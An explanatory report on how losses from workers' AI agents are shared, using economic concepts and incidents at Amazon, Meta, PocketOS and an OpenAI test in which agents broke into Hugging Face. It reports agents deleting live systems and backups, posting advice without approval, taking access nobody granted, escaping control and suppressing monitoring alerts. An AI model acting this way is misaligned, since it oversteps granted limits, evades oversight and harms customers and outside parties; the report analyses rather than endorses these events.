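# Who bears the cost when a worker's AI agent causes harm

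## Who can lose when a worker's AI agent causes harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands, changing records or sending messages. For example, an agent with access to a mailbox can send an apology to a customer, not just draft one as a chatbot would. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, similarly describes agents as systems that make decisions autonomously and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals".

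Employees now use agents for ordinary office work, and an agent that misreads an instruction can delete data, expose private records or bill the wrong person. The worker who gave the instruction often does not bear the cost. Some of the loss falls on people who never knew an agent was involved, and employment law, liability law, vendors' contracts and insurance policies then shift parts of it between parties. Who finally bears the loss matters to the people harmed and to workers deciding how closely to watch their agents.

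### How an agent comes to act with the worker's access

A typical agent works in a loop. The worker types an instruction, and the agent's software passes it to the model along with any context it has gathered. The model picks an action, such as looking up rows in a table or running a command. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model keeps picking actions until it treats the task as finished. The worker may approve every step, some steps, or none.

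An agent needs permission from each system it acts on, and that permission usually comes with an account. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*, documentation for a preview product, describes two ways to give an agent permission. The agent can have its own identity and permissions, or it can receive a token (a digital pass) from the worker and perform actions "as if the user is performing them", with the worker's permissions. A coding agent on a worker's machine can also have the same access as the worker. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that a command they approve can write anywhere their own account can, unless they confine it with a separate setting. Interactive sessions now start in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the worker's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe.

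An agent's access limits the damage it can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber security agencies, ties the level of risk directly to the privileges an agent holds. In one of its scenarios, a firm gives an agent broad write access to install software patches. Someone outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

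That ceiling tends to be high. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* cites an industry report that found that 96% of permissions go unused over 90 days, while 31% of workers can modify or delete data. Agents with their own permissions are not much more restricted. Sutherland's *AI Tools Are Provided Full Enterprise Access* (2026) covers a report by the company Ospin, which found that 60% of the agents that went beyond default settings had access to everything, whatever their task required. Employees without an engineering background had built 67% of agents. These are rough industry figures, but they suggest that nobody had an agent in mind when granting much of this access.

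An agent's use of a worker's access also makes it harder to tell who did what. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services cannot see, and it recommends tokens that name both the person who delegated the task and the agent that performed it. Booth and colleagues still list as an open question how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization.

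### One task and the people a mistake can reach

Suppose a sales employee asks an agent to tidy the firm's customer database by merging duplicate entries and removing dead ones. The agent merges the records of different people who share a name, and treats every customer without an order in the past year as dead. Here the employee is the worker, who supplies both the task and the access, and the firm is the employer. The vendors are the companies that supply the model, the agent product and the cloud service that hosts the database.

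| Party | What they can lose | How it could happen here |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Time, job, reputation, sometimes money | A weekend spent restoring records, a lost bonus, a dismissal to explain to the next employer |
| Coworkers | Time, money, reputation | Sales staff rebuild their contact lists, miss commission and take the angry calls |
| Firm | Money, data, reputation | Recovery costs, lost orders, refunds, possibly damages or fines |
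| Customers | Data, money, time | One customer's invoices go to another; a repeat delivery never arrives |
| Outsiders, who have no contract with the firm | Money, data, reputation | A stranger at a wrongly merged address receives demands for someone else's debt |
| Vendors | Money, time, reputation | Support work, refunds, lost sales, a lawsuit |
| Insurers | Money | A claim under the firm's policy or a vendor's |

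How bad each of these gets depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the mistake. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, count deleting a database among the irreversible tasks that call for stricter safeguards than flagging an entry for someone to look at. The clean-up takes an afternoon if the firm has a good backup, but otherwise the firm may lose its customers. Speed matters too, as Spinellis (2026) points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*. An agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one, so a small misunderstanding gets copied into every record it fits.

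The people in the outsiders' row are easy to forget because they don't appear in the firm's accounts until they complain. The harm to them can be minor. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a consumer case from August 2026 in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

Some losses happen without an accident. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks and sorted them by the kind of harm. The agent did the task alone in 91% of the scenarios involving financial loss, but assisted a worker in 97% of those involving the erosion of workers' skills and oversight. On this evidence, a firm that keeps a person in the loop may reduce its own risk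 of financial loss while the worker gradually loses skills. The evidence is thin because the scenarios are imagined, so the percentages don't measure how often either harm occurs. Workers who checked a sample did find the scenarios plausible.

### Risk externalization, moral hazard and loss share

Risk externalization means taking a risk whose losses fall partly on others who did not choose it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) use the phrase "externality of action" when discussing agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The customers in the example clearly fit the definition, because nobody asked them. Whether the firm fits depends on how the agent came to be used. The firm chose the risk, at least in general terms, if it bought the agent and told staff to use it, but not if the worker connected a personal account to the database.

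Unapproved use of AI tools at work appears to be common. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey of 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives, 52% of the workers said they had used AI tools at work without approval. The figure is at best a rough guide to how often a worker exposes a firm to an agent it never agreed to, because the question covered chatbots as well as agents and Okta sells software for controlling this kind of access.

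Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears part of the loss. A worker can externalize risk without moral hazard if they check an agent's work as closely as they would if every customer record were their own. We can't tell whether workers do this from a list of who can lose, only from evidence of how they behave.

A worker's loss share is the fraction of the total expected loss that the worker expects to bear personally. Suppose the database clean-up has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong, and a failure would cost everyone together $200,000, so the expected loss is $2,000. If the worker expects to bear $4,000 of the cost of a failure, through unpaid evenings and a smaller bonus, their part of the expected loss is $40 and their loss share is 2%. If a failure would also get the worker dismissed, and losing the job would cost them a further $50,000, the total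 cost of a failure rises to $250,000, the worker's part to $54,000, and the loss share to about 22%.

The same clean-up therefore yields very different loss shares depending on what the worker expects to happen to them afterwards. A worker who wrongly expects forgiveness has a low loss share until the personnel department tells them otherwise. By then, any effect on how carefully they use the agent has already occurred.

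### Who suffers, who pays, who could have prevented it

When a worker's AI agent causes harm, one party may suffer first, another may pay in the end, and a third may have been able to prevent the harm most cheaply. People who argue about responsibility for agents often fail to distinguish these three roles.

The customer whose invoices went to a stranger suffers first. The firm may then compensate the customer, and its insurer may reimburse the firm for the part of the loss that the policy covers. The insurer may recover some of that through a higher premium next year. The worker could have prevented the error by spending ten minutes reading the list of proposed merges. An administrator could have let the agent propose changes but not make them, and the vendor could have built a preview screen once for all of its customers. Which of these precautions would have cost the least has little to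 do with whose invoices were sent to the wrong person.

The standard term for the party who could have avoided an accident at least cost is the "cheapest cost avoider." The legal scholar Guido Calabresi coined it and proposed holding that party strictly liable, meaning liable whether or not it took reasonable care. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes the three kinds of cost behind this idea: the cost of injuries together with the cost of avoiding them, the cost of spreading the risk, and the cost of administering the system. These can conflict, as when making the firm pay spreads the loss well even though the vendor could have prevented it for less. Similarly, a careful inquiry into every accident might identify the right party each time but cost more than the accidents.

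*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents, placing responsibility on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The company providing the agent would answer for actions outside the agent's authority and for failing to keep required logs. The platform the agent acts on would answer for negligent security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. The database mistake is hard to place in this scheme because the worker intended nothing wrong and the agent arguably did what it was told. The scheme also doesn't settle whether the account holder in an office is the worker or the firm, which would be much of the dispute between them.

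Applying any rule of this kind also requires establishing what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that fragmented logs and chains of agents can make it hard to find which component or design choice caused an error. When the logs don't show the cause, the worker whose account the agent used may be the easiest person to identify.

### When moving a loss becomes a problem

It is not wrong in itself for a loss to fall on someone other than the person who set the agent going. Employment has always worked this way. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), describing the economist Bengt Holmström's work, explains that an employer who could watch everything an employee did would simply pay for effort. Employers usually see only the results, so they link pay to those. But results also depend on luck, so the employee's pay does too. MPR News' *Nobel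 Prize in Economics given to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom* (2016) reports that the Nobel committee credited Holmström with the early insight that high-risk industries should lean towards fixed salaries.

In the invented clean-up, for example, a worker who runs it once faces a 1 in 100 chance of losing $200,000, which would ruin most employees. A firm whose staff run 500 such clean-ups a year can expect about five failures, costing around $1 million, and can budget for that or insure against it. If workers bore the whole loss, harm from agents would fall mainly because sensible people would refuse to use them, even for tasks well worth the risk.

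Protection from the loss becomes a problem when it changes what people do. The worker may take less care, for example by skipping the backup, approving a list of deletions without checking it, or giving the agent more access than the job needs. Protection can also raise the activity level, which is how often someone does the risky activity. A careful worker who has an agent reorganize the database every night may cause more expected harm than a careless one who does it once a year. Spinellis notes that agents' low cost can encourage people to delegate tasks that weren't worth doing. If the worker saves an hour and the customers bear the risk, the task can look worthwhile to the worker even when the expected harm to everyone outweighs the benefit.

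### Two rival worries

One worry is that workers take risks with AI agents when other people bear the losses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) supports this worry with a theoretical model. In the model, the worker weighs a personal benefit from success against a personal loss from failure and the effort of doing or checking the work, while the employer has a different benefit and loss. Delegating to an AI system can therefore benefit the worker and harm the employer, even when the worker is perfectly rational and knows how good the system is. This result depends on the model's assumptions and does not establish that workers with agents behave this way, or how many do.

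The opposite worry is that workers take the blame for risks their employers chose. Huang and colleagues observe that employers increasingly expect workers to use AI while a human remains responsible for the result. Often the employer also sets the agent's access and writes the rules, sometimes badly. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called their AI policies very clear, while 57% of workers found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Spinellis argues that managers "delegate execution, not accountability", and cites the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995, after the trader Nick Leeson had concealed huge losses. The inquiry found that management had failed to understand what Leeson was doing, to separate duties or to act on warnings. Leeson's conduct was far worse than giving an agent a vague instruction. A worker who was told to use an agent, with permissions the IT department set years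 earlier, has a much stronger claim than Leeson that management is at fault.

The two worries imply different shares of the loss for workers. Workers who gamble choose the risk and expect to bear little of the loss, while workers who take the blame bear much of the loss from a risk they had little say in. Both can be true of a single accident. The sales employee may have skipped a ten-minute check because the records belonged to somebody else, and the firm may have given every salesperson permission to delete the whole customer list, then dismissed the one whose agent used it.

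## Four incidents and who paid for them

Between December 2025 and July 2026, AI agents caused incidents at four companies for which public information lets us trace some of the losses. At Amazon and Meta, an employee ran the agent. At PocketOS, a small software company, the founder ran it. At OpenAI, the agents were part of a test of the company's own models, and the main victim was another company. We know fairly well what broke in each case but much less about who paid, and almost nothing is public about what happened to the workers.

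### Amazon: an outage and a missing second approval

Kiro is an AI coding agent made by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. In mid-December 2025, an AWS engineer let Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro deleted the environment the system ran in to recreate it, causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times reported these details after speaking to four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes its reporting.

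The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon says computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted it about the interruption. The harm to any one customer was probably small, since they just couldn't look up their costs for about half a day. For comparison, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* mentions a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier that took ChatGPT offline.

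Kiro had the engineer's permissions because, according to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. A change like this would normally have required a second person's approval, but this engineer didn't need it.

Amazon rejected the newspaper's account and called the outage "user error, not AI error". It blamed a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that someone had made too broad. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing the commands, and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. A spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before every action, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

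The two accounts differ mostly in what they call the cause. Both describe an engineer who used Kiro with very broad permissions, and Amazon's later decision to require peer review fits the report that nobody else had to check the change. "User error" could refer to either the engineer who gave Kiro the task or whoever configured the role. The words "than expected" suggest that the engineer may not have known how much the agent could delete. An engineer who doesn't know that can't weigh the risk or knowingly impose it on others.

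The best evidence of carelessness comes from a senior AWS employee, who told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable", but this is the account of one anonymous person after the event. Amazon's account also has a weakness, because Kiro is its own product and it has a commercial reason to blame the person using it.

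Amazon's later safeguards are more informative than either side's choice of words. The company made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use, and trained staff. If one engineer had broken a rule that everyone else followed, Amazon would have had less reason to change the rules for everyone. The new requirement suggests that Amazon could have prevented the outage by having a colleague spend a few minutes reviewing the change. It also puts a burden on coworkers, who now spend that time reviewing other people's changes.

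Amazon's statement mentions no refunds to customers and no discipline for the engineer. AWS presumably paid for the repair and the new safeguards, and any customer who needed spending figures that day had to wait. The engineer's reputation may have suffered, since colleagues probably knew whose "user error" it was.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident hadn't affected any AWS service that customers use, and then in its public rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements might be consistent with a failure inside the company that no customer noticed. In that case, only Amazon and the employees who fixed the failure would have lost anything.

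A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents in a single week, including a six-hour one that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. Amazon's retail technology staff then met to discuss the outages. The Financial Times reported that an early draft of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the line before the meeting.

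Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again attributed the failure to user error, but added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Roytburg reports this denial alongside a note, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

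By Amazon's account, the engineer trusted bad advice, and the company had left in place an outdated wiki and a system in which one error could spread. Roytburg adds that Amazon had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools, so relying on one was only partly the engineer's choice. Shoppers lost out, and presumably so did the sellers who missed their orders. Amazon didn't say in its statement which outage involved the bad advice. It could have been the six-hour failure or a much smaller one, so we can't tell how much of the week's losses were related to AI.

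### Meta: advice that a coworker followed

Bad advice from an AI tool also led to an incident at Meta in March 2026. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. A coworker followed the advice, and for about two hours employees without authorization could see sensitive company and user data.

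The agent needed to read a forum post, but it could also write one, and the access that mattered, posting, looks harmless. The exposure happened through the coworker's permissions, so tight limits on the data the agent could reach would not have prevented it. Someone would have had to stop the agent from posting, or stop the coworker from acting on the post without checking it.

The coworker took the step that exposed the data but hadn't chosen to use an agent. If the answer appeared under the engineer's name, the coworker may not have realized that the engineer hadn't approved it. People often give each other bad advice on work forums, but a colleague who writes an answer has at least had a chance to notice that it's wrong, and readers rely on that.

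Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Presumably this means that nobody misused the data, though people may still have seen it. If Meta is right, the users whose data was exposed were at risk for two hours but suffered no loss. That risk still counts toward the expected loss from using the agent, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still endangered people. But there is no damage to compensate, and users who don't know that their data was exposed can't complain.

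Meta therefore bore the visible cost, which was the staff time spent on what The Information called a major security alert. It is unclear whether Meta disciplined the engineer or the coworker. If it had warned only the coworker, the engineer's share of the loss would have been close to zero, even though the engineer had started the agent.

### PocketOS: an owner's agent deletes the database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, when the agent deleted the company's production database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the task was routine and belonged in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers try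 out changes. But the agent used a root API token, a digital key with very broad powers, to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database and the backups of the storage volume it was on.

The loss quickly reached PocketOS's customers. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted business for some clients. A rental company that can't see its reservations doesn't know who is about to arrive, which cars are out or who has already paid. Its staff have to reconstruct this by hand or turn people away. The rental companies at least had a contract with PocketOS,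 while the drivers waiting at their counters had none and had probably never heard of it.

On April 30, Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway had both confirmed that PocketOS got its data back. The recovery limited a possibly permanent loss to a weekend of disruption, but it couldn't bring back any rental that had gone to a competitor in the meantime. It is unclear whether PocketOS refunded any customers or whether a vendor paid PocketOS anything.

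Railway contributed heavily to the damage. The agent sent a destructive command, but Railway's service let a single command delete the backups along with the data. A recent copy that the command couldn't reach would have made the same mistake far less damaging. Posting on X as lifeof_jer, Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors and named Cursor's agent and Railway's API, the interface through which software sends Railway commands.

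Crane had an obvious interest in blaming the vendors, and Leib counted more than 6.8 million views of his post within days. PocketOS had some responsibility too. A key that could delete everything was stored where the agent could use it, and the company apparently had no separate copy of its data that it could switch to quickly. Any of the three companies could have prevented the loss, but the public accounts don't show which could have done so most cheaply.

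Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken, which his post called a written confession. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation of an action even when the explanation is inaccurate. It also doesn't help the people who lost money, since an agent has no assets to compensate them with.

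Crane's case differs from those at Amazon and Meta mainly because he was risking his own company. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outage like this costs the software company $60,000 in staff time and lost subscriptions, and costs its customers $140,000 in missed rentals. A sole owner who compensates nobody bears 30% of the loss. An employee who caused the same outage and gave up a few weekends, worth $2,000, would bear 1%. If the customers can make the company pay for their losses in full, the owner's share rises to 100%, while the employee's stays at 1% unless the company passes on some of the bill. An owner's share therefore depends heavily on contracts, liability law, and whether the company has enough money to pay.

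Crane's larger stake did not prevent the accident. A single case can't show how much ownership affects care, but this one shows that a database can be lost even when no employee is risking someone else's money. Crane's complaint about the vendors suggests that he hadn't realized how much one command could delete, and people don't guard against a risk they don't know about, however much of the loss they would bear.

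### OpenAI and Hugging Face: the victim cleans up

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that it had run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It had meant to limit the agents' network access to installing software packages.

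The agents at Amazon, Meta and PocketOS caused harm through access that someone had given to them or to a coworker, perhaps without much thought, whereas OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had granted. Hugging Face had no say in the test that put it at risk, which makes this the clearest case of risk externalization among the four.

Hugging Face did much of the clean-up before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also had to reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

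While investigating, Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its team then ran an openly downloadable model on its own hardware. OpenAI had switched off such filters on the attacking side.

Hugging Face's users also bore a small part of the burden. The company advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This might take ten minutes, and users are unlikely to seek compensation for it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no total cost for any of this.

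OpenAI's own costs are easier to estimate. The company said it spent 3 million hours of computing time on specialized chips investigating the incident. Experts who spoke to Forlini for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, and Forlini considered about $7 million a safe estimate. Some of this may not have been extra spending, because OpenAI could have diverted computing time from its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports further costs, including new safeguards that add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI described these safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

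None of that spending reimbursed Hugging Face. OpenAI helped in kind by working with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation and giving it access to a program that lets trusted defenders use OpenAI's cyber models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also asked OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defenses. As The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out, he wasn't asking for cash. The $100 million is therefore a poor guide to what the attack cost Hugging Face.

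Delangue didn't want to sue OpenAI. In an interview covered in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026), he described Hugging Face as a startup of about 200 people without the "legal resources or the will" for a court case, and said he was having good conversations with OpenAI. On July 21, the day OpenAI came forward, he had said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to the $100 million.

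His reluctance affects who pays as much as any legal rule does. A small company that can't afford a lawsuit, or that values a much larger company as a partner, may bear the loss itself even when a court would have awarded damages. OpenAI can reasonably expect many other victims to do the same, so it expects to bear a smaller share of the loss from a test like this.

OpenAI found that its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the owners. Each owner then had to check and secure an account, despite having even less connection to OpenAI's test than Hugging Face had.

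Some targets have far fewer resources than a 200-person startup. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July 2026, an agent targeted the maintainer of an open-source software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted. A maintainer is often one person working without a security team or a lawyer. Even a failed attack can take them hours to check, and they would find it much harder than Hugging Face to trace a successful one to its source.

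It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI lost a job or a bonus over the incident. OpenAI describes the missing filters as part of how it runs this evaluation, and it names no employee who chose to take the risk. If that is right, OpenAI fits the role of risk-taker better than any one researcher does.

### What California alleges and seeks

The first lawsuit over the attack was filed against OpenAI in September 2026 by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit that had no part in the attack. The group claims a right to sue because it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorization. The group seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case.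 OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

California followed on November 16 with the first suit by a state over the attacks, according to Jones (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. He claims this violates California's Unfair Competition Law and makes OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a whole community shares.

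Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these cases, Xinhua reports. Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

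Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He is also asking for three kinds of payment:

- Civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants
- Restitution of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- The surrender of any profits from the alleged violations

The penalties could be trivial or large depending on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once each against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what OpenAI's own investigation cost. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the agents allegedly carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. If the court counted each of those actions instead, the total would be $88 million. Neither total is a prediction, and a court might instead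 count misleading statements or the people who relied on them.

The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) presents the suit as a matter of who pays, arguing that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. But little of any money California wins is likely to reach those who have already paid. Civil penalties normally go to the government. Restitution returns what a defendant improperly obtained, and Hugging Face's clean-up money went to its own staff and outside specialists, not to OpenAI. Hugging Face could therefore remain uncompensated even if California wins on every point.

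The suit could still affect how much risk OpenAI takes. That effect depends on how much the company expects to pay, and very little on who receives the money. A penalty can therefore discourage another careless test without compensating anyone for the last one.

### The cases side by side

These incidents are not a representative sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often workers' agents cause harm. The public learned of the Amazon outage because employees talked to a newspaper, and of the Meta exposure because a reporter saw internal documents. Crane, as an owner, was free to publish his own story, but employees usually aren't. The Stack notes that Amazon publishes only about one full outage post-mortem a year. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of its incidents. The failures that become public are probably more dramatic than most, and they more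 often involve well-known companies.

Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which nobody has counted across firms. Surveys don't provide a rate either. PYMNTS found that 57.1% of companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue had reported incidents or losses involving malicious bots and AI agents. That question covers attacks by criminals' software, so the result is of little use for estimating how often an employee's own agent causes accidents.

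The table shows who bore the losses, as far as public accounts allow. Of the March outages at Amazon, it includes only the one in which the company acknowledged that an AI tool had played a part.

| Incident | Who chose the risk | Who lost first | Who finally paid | What apparently remains unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Cost Explorer, December 2025 | The engineer who let Kiro act, and AWS, which allowed the access without a second approval | AWS customers in one region of mainland China | AWS, for the repair and new safeguards | Customers' lost use of the tool; coworkers' time spent on reviews |
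| Amazon's shopping website, March 2026 | The engineer who followed the advice, and Amazon, which encouraged use of the tools | Probably shoppers and sellers | Amazon, for the repair and any sales it lost | Shoppers' time and sellers' missed orders |
| Meta, March 2026 | The engineer who ran the agent, and the coworker who acted on its advice | Users whose data was exposed | Meta, for the response | Any loss of privacy |
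| PocketOS, April 2026 | The founder, using services whose design made the mistake worse | PocketOS and its car rental customers | PocketOS and the rental companies, each for its own losses unless someone reimbursed them | Missed rentals and the time of stranded drivers |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, for its clean-up; OpenAI, for its own investigation | Hugging Face's costs, unless OpenAI has settled privately; the time of its users and of the other account owners |

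## Why a worker may check an agent's work too little

In the incidents at Amazon and Meta, an employee could probably have prevented the damage by checking an agent's proposal more closely. It is unclear why nobody did. The employees needn't have been lazy or reckless, because a person who checks an agent's work may put in all the effort while other people get most of the benefit.

### When a check is worth its cost

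Let c be the value of the time and effort a check takes, and let L be the total loss if the agent causes harm, including any part the worker suffers. A check lowers the chance of that harm by d, so it saves d × L on average. A check is worthwhile for everyone together when d × L is greater than c. But the worker bears only a fraction of the loss, the loss share s, so a check is worthwhile for the worker only when s × d × L is greater than c.

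Suppose an agent is about to update a firm's customer records, and a serious mistake would cause $100,000 in total losses. Without a check, the chance of that mistake is 1 in 500. Carefully checking the proposed changes takes $60 worth of the worker's effort and cuts the chance to 1 in 5,000. If the worker expects to bear $10,000 of the loss personally, their loss share is 10%.

| | Expected loss without the check | Expected loss with the check | Saving | Saving minus the $60 of effort |
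|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $200 | $20 | $180 | $120 gain |
| The worker alone | $20 | $2 | $18 | $42 loss |

The worker therefore skips a check that would have left everyone together $120 better off. The worker breaks even on the check when their share of the loss is c / (d × L), which here is 60/180, or one third. They would have to expect to lose about $33,300 personally from a failure before the check was worth doing.

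Dividing a loss causes another problem when several people could each take a precaution. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 1982 result by Bengt Holmström about people who produce something jointly. People who each receive only a share of the return put in too little effort, and in general no way of dividing the return solves this without monitoring or outside penalties.

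Shares of a loss can't add up to more than 100%, which limits how many people can have a financial reason to prevent it. If a worker, a coworker and an administrator could each take a separate $60 precaution that saves $180, each would need to bear a third of the loss for the precaution to be worth its cost. That would leave no share for a fourth person.

### What the employer cannot see

An employer usually sees whether an update went well, but not whether anyone checked it. Economists call this a hidden-action problem. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, showed that the best available contract is a compromise between encouraging effort and protecting the worker from bad luck. Under that contract, the worker still puts in less effort than the employer would like. In his numerical example, a repairman puts in half as much effort when the employer can't observe it as when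 it can.

In that model, the best bonuses and penalties depend on how strong the evidence is that the worker made the effort. A clean update of the customer records is very weak evidence of a check, because 99.8% of unchecked updates also turn out fine. A failure is stronger evidence that the worker didn't check, since it is ten times as likely without a check. But if half of all workers check, about 1 in 11 failures will still happen to someone who did, so a firm that punishes every failure harshly will sometimes punish a careful employee.

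More reliable agents make this harder. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who review an AI system's output and whose pay depends only on whether the final result is correct. It proves that the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. With a simple bonus for each correct result, that pay grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. In the customer records example, the firm would have to offer about $33,300 for every correct update to make the $60 check worthwhile for a worker with no other stake in the outcome.

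Firms may also give more reliable agents bigger jobs. If both chances of failure fell by a factor of ten but the possible loss rose to $1 million, the check would still save $180. But the worker would now do the check only if they expected a failure to cost them about $333,000 personally, more than many employees could pay.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) argues that AI can also make it more expensive for a firm to encourage careful work. The paper assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for careful work. Suppose careful work costs an employee $100 of effort and always succeeds, while acceptable work costs $60 and succeeds 90% of the time. If the firm pays only for success, it must offer at least $400 for each success to make the extra $40 of effort worthwhile. If AI lowers the two costs to $90 and $20, the gap grows to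 $70 and the required pay rises to $700.

The firm may then stop paying workers to be careful and redesign the job around narrower, lower-paid work. In that case, the firm has chosen the lower standard, even though the worker skips the check. The assumption about costs is based on studies of tasks such as writing and customer support, so it may not hold for agents that act on live systems.

### Output targets and pressure to use AI

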